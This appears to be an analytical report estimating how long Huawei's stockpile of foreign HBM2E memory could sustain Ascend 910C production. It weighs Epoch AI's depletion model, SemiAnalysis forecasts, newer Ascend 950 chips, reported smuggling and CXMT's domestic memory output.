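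SemiAnalysis's estimate of 11.4 million is plausible and falls in the upper half of the range. It could be about right even if the December figure is too high, because the first-half evidence suggests larger early purchases than SemiAnalysis's numbers imply. Samsung's accounts can't be used to check the rest of the 13 million. The teardown confirms that there was some SK Hynix memory but doesn't show how much.

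The figure of 7 million stacks has the least support if it covers only December, because Samsung couldn't have made that many in a month and there is no independent evidence that it had millions in storage. If the figure covers October to December, it is high but believable.

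## How long the stockpile could last

Patel and colleagues give a figure of 1.6 million 910Cs. Each chip uses eight stacks, so Huawei could make that many from 13 million stacks only if every assembled chip worked. When a chip fails, its eight stacks are normally lost too, and at a packaging yield of 80 percent the same memory is enough for only 1.3 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 653,000 910Cs and about 150,000 other Ascends. At that rate, enough memory for 1.3 million 910Cs would last a little under two years.

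Huawei almost certainly had less than that when the controls took effect, because other companies bought some of the memory and Huawei had probably used some already.

### Epoch AI's depletion model

Epoch AI allows for the other buyers and for some of the earlier use. It publishes its inputs, so readers can redo the calculation:

1. Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks. That is 10.4 million stacks, or 166.4 million GB at 16 GB each.
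2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, this took 121.6 million GB.
3. Huawei therefore entered 2026 with 44.8 million GB, or 2.8 million stacks.
4. After the same packaging losses, that is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI gives a higher total for 2026, 430,000 910Cs, because it also counts HBM that reached China in 2025 despite the controls. It assumes that Huawei used this memory in 910Cs that year, saving enough of the old stock for another 150,000 chips.

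The extra 150,000 is much less certain than the 280,000. Epoch AI derives it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, which it converts into memory at an assumed $15 per GB, and calls the result a scenario rather than a point estimate. It also assumes that the later arrivals were HBM3 or HBM3E, which could have replaced HBM2E only if the 910C accepts the newer memory. The chips that TechInsights opened contained HBM2E. If the later arrivals were HBM2E, as SemiAnalysis alleged, the total is the same.

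### How much the answer depends on the inputs

By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei had used 73 percent of its stock by the end of 2025. The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so a modest change to either one changes it substantially. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time and excludes the 150,000 chips from later arrivals.

| Input changed | 910Cs that the remaining stock could supply in 2026 |
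|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's own inputs) | 280,000 |
| Huawei's share 90 percent | 410,000 |
| Huawei's share 70 percent | 150,000 |
| Huawei's share 60 percent | 20,000 |
| Total of 11.4 million stacks | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield 90 percent | 410,000 |
| Packaging yield 70 percent | 150,000 |
| 10 percent more 910Cs made by the end of 2025 | 220,000 |

Huawei's share has the least evidence of any input, and each ten percentage points of it change the estimate by 130,000 chips. Errors can also add up. If Huawei's share were 70 percent of 11.4 million stacks, enough memory would remain for fewer than 40,000 chips. If the yield were also 70 percent, Huawei could not have made all the chips that Epoch AI estimates it made by the end of 2025.

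The model also counts the 13 million stacks as stock on hand in late 2024, and subtracts only the stacks used in chips that Huawei made from then on. If the figure is instead cumulative deliveries since January 2024, the model should also subtract the stacks used in chips made earlier that year.

SemiAnalysis's production estimates allow a rough correction. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If all of these were 910Bs except the 910Cs shipped in 2025, they would have used about 9.8 million stacks at an 80 percent yield. That would leave fewer than 600,000 of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks, enough for about 58,000 910Cs, or roughly one month's production at the 2025 rate.

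The correction is smaller if Huawei made fewer chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports of only 200,000 910Bs that year, which would leave enough memory for about 210,000 910Cs. Some chips made in early 2024 must also have contained memory bought in 2023, which a count starting in January would exclude.

### Why the production estimates are weak confirmation

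Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascends in 2025 is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's 805,000. This agreement may not be independent support for the production figures or the stockpile estimate, because the former may depend on the latter.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough processor dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, on top of the dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. They wrote that China could easily make more than 805,000 Ascends that year but would not, "because they do not have enough HBM". Their figure for finished chips therefore already depends on their judgement of how much memory Huawei had. Subtracting the memory in those chips from the stockpile leaves it nearly empty, but that result mostly restates their judgement.

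Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei had used 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025, more than the 6 million at the low end of the range consistent with Samsung's accounts. If someone had counted 910,000 finished chips without reference to memory, the low end would look doubtful, unless much more HBM arrived later or from other suppliers. The available estimates can't rule out the low end this way. Patel and colleagues dismiss a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends as "significantly off the mark", and the size of that disagreement shows how little outsiders know about Huawei's output.

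### The forecasts of when it would run out

In March 2025, CSIS estimated that China had enough of the memory for at least a full year of production, which implied that it would last until at least about the beginning of 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Erich Grunewald, who forecast China's 2026 supply of AI computing power on the website The Substrate, judged that the stock had probably run out. Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026.

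These forecasts differ less than they appear to. Epoch AI's remainder of 280,000 910Cs equals about five and a half months of production at the 2025 rate, or between one and four months after subtracting all of 2024's production. A small error in yield or in Huawei's share could move the date from December 2025 to the middle of 2026. None of the four forecasts uses an inventory figure from Huawei, so nobody outside the company can say which was most accurate.

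The stockpile is also unlikely to have run out all at once. Huawei could slow production of the 910C to make the memory last, and another Chinese company could still have unused HBM2E after Huawei ran out.

Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would not be able to make even a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. But half of those chips don't use HBM. The other 750,000 are 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 of a newer model, the 950DT. SemiAnalysis may therefore have been right about the memory but underestimated the number of chips, because Huawei found a way to build some of them without HBM.

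### Newer chips and other kinds of memory

Huawei's 2026 generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory that is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM common in phones. Chinese factories make LPDDR in large quantities. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes (TB) per second, half that of the 910C. The 950DT uses HBM and has a bandwidth of 4 TB per second.

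The stockpiled HBM2E doesn't suit the 950DT. The chip holds four stacks, and even its smaller 96 GB version needs 24 GB in each. Four of the old 16 GB stacks would supply only 64 GB. They would also be too slow, since four Samsung stacks at 410 GB per second each deliver about 1.6 TB per second, no faster than the cheaper memory on the 950PR. Huawei would be using scarce HBM to get half the 950PR's capacity and no gain in speed. Epoch AI therefore assigns all the remaining HBM2E to the 910C.

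The 950PR helps because Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a chip running a language model processes the user's whole prompt at once. Prefill takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data the chip reads. In the next stage, decode, the chip produces the answer a piece at a time and has to reread much of the model's data each time, so slow memory does more harm. Using the 950PR for prefill leaves the scarce HBM for chips that handle decode. Patel and colleagues' objection to slower memory is weaker for a chip that handles only prefill.

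Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Making that many 910Cs instead would take 7.5 million HBM2E stacks, including packaging losses, which is well over twice what Huawei has left at the start of the year in the model. The 950PR lets Huawei keep increasing its chip shipments while its HBM2E stock runs down.

### Later arrivals and the shortage of 2026

Some foreign HBM has continued to reach China since the controls, but the amount is not reliably known. Patel and colleagues warned in September 2025 that there could be sources other than CoAsia. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 works out to about 24 million GB for Huawei, equal to 1.5 million of the older 16 GB stacks. For 2026, Epoch AI assumes enough HBM3 or HBM3E for 80,000 950DT chips.

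In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described continued smuggling. According to Stan's summary, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A chip broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Stan also quotes TechRadar's objection that the story relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes.

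If the broker's price of $4,000 per stack is typical, the later arrivals may be smaller than Epoch AI assumes, because the same money would buy less memory. HBM3E stacks usually hold 24 or 36 GB, so that price is about $110 to $170 per GB, roughly seven to eleven times the $15 in the model. The reduction would apply mainly to the 2026 estimate, and only to the extent that the distributors' prices rose with the street price.

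Other reports also point to a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, says Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September, 20 to 50 percent more than two months before. Three smaller Chinese chip designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, also raised their prices. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

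This is only indirect evidence about the HBM2E. The broker was quoting a newer product, and the customers looking for memory wanted it for a chip two generations after the 910C. Huawei could have plenty of HBM2E and still be very short of HBM3E, because HBM2E doesn't meet the needs of its new chips. Memory prices were also rising worldwide. Wang and colleagues describe a "once-in-four-decades shortage" and estimate that CXMT's average DRAM price rose by roughly 57 percent in the first quarter of 2026, although the company sold hardly any HBM.

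The most relevant sign is that the Ascend 910C, which uses the stockpiled HBM2E, had sold out in China by late August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). The HBM2E may have been gone or nearly gone by then, but strong demand or a shortage of processor dies could also explain the sellout. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, and SMIC may have moved production to the 950's smaller dies, which are easier to make.

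### CXMT as a replacement

CXMT is the main candidate to replace the foreign memory, but it was not yet producing HBM in large quantities in late 2026. Forecasts of its output for the year ranged from about 2 million stacks (Patel and colleagues) to about 7 million, and the later evidence fits the lower figure better. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's HBM capacity would grow from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 30,000 a year later. If the growth was steady, CXMT could process around 210,000 wafers over the year. At 500 dies per wafer and eight dies per stack, more than half of the dies would have to end up in working stacks for CXMT to reach 7 million. Reuters's sources put the yield of its HBM3E at only 20 to 30 percent, which would give 2.6 to 3.9 million stacks. Output for 2026 would be lower still, because wafers started late in the year would not become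 finished memory until 2027. Reports differ on how far production had got. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* relayed a claim that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand in 2027, while Reuters's own sources said in October that limited production would begin within two months. On November 25, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, but also said, without naming a source, that Huawei was shipping its own HBM.
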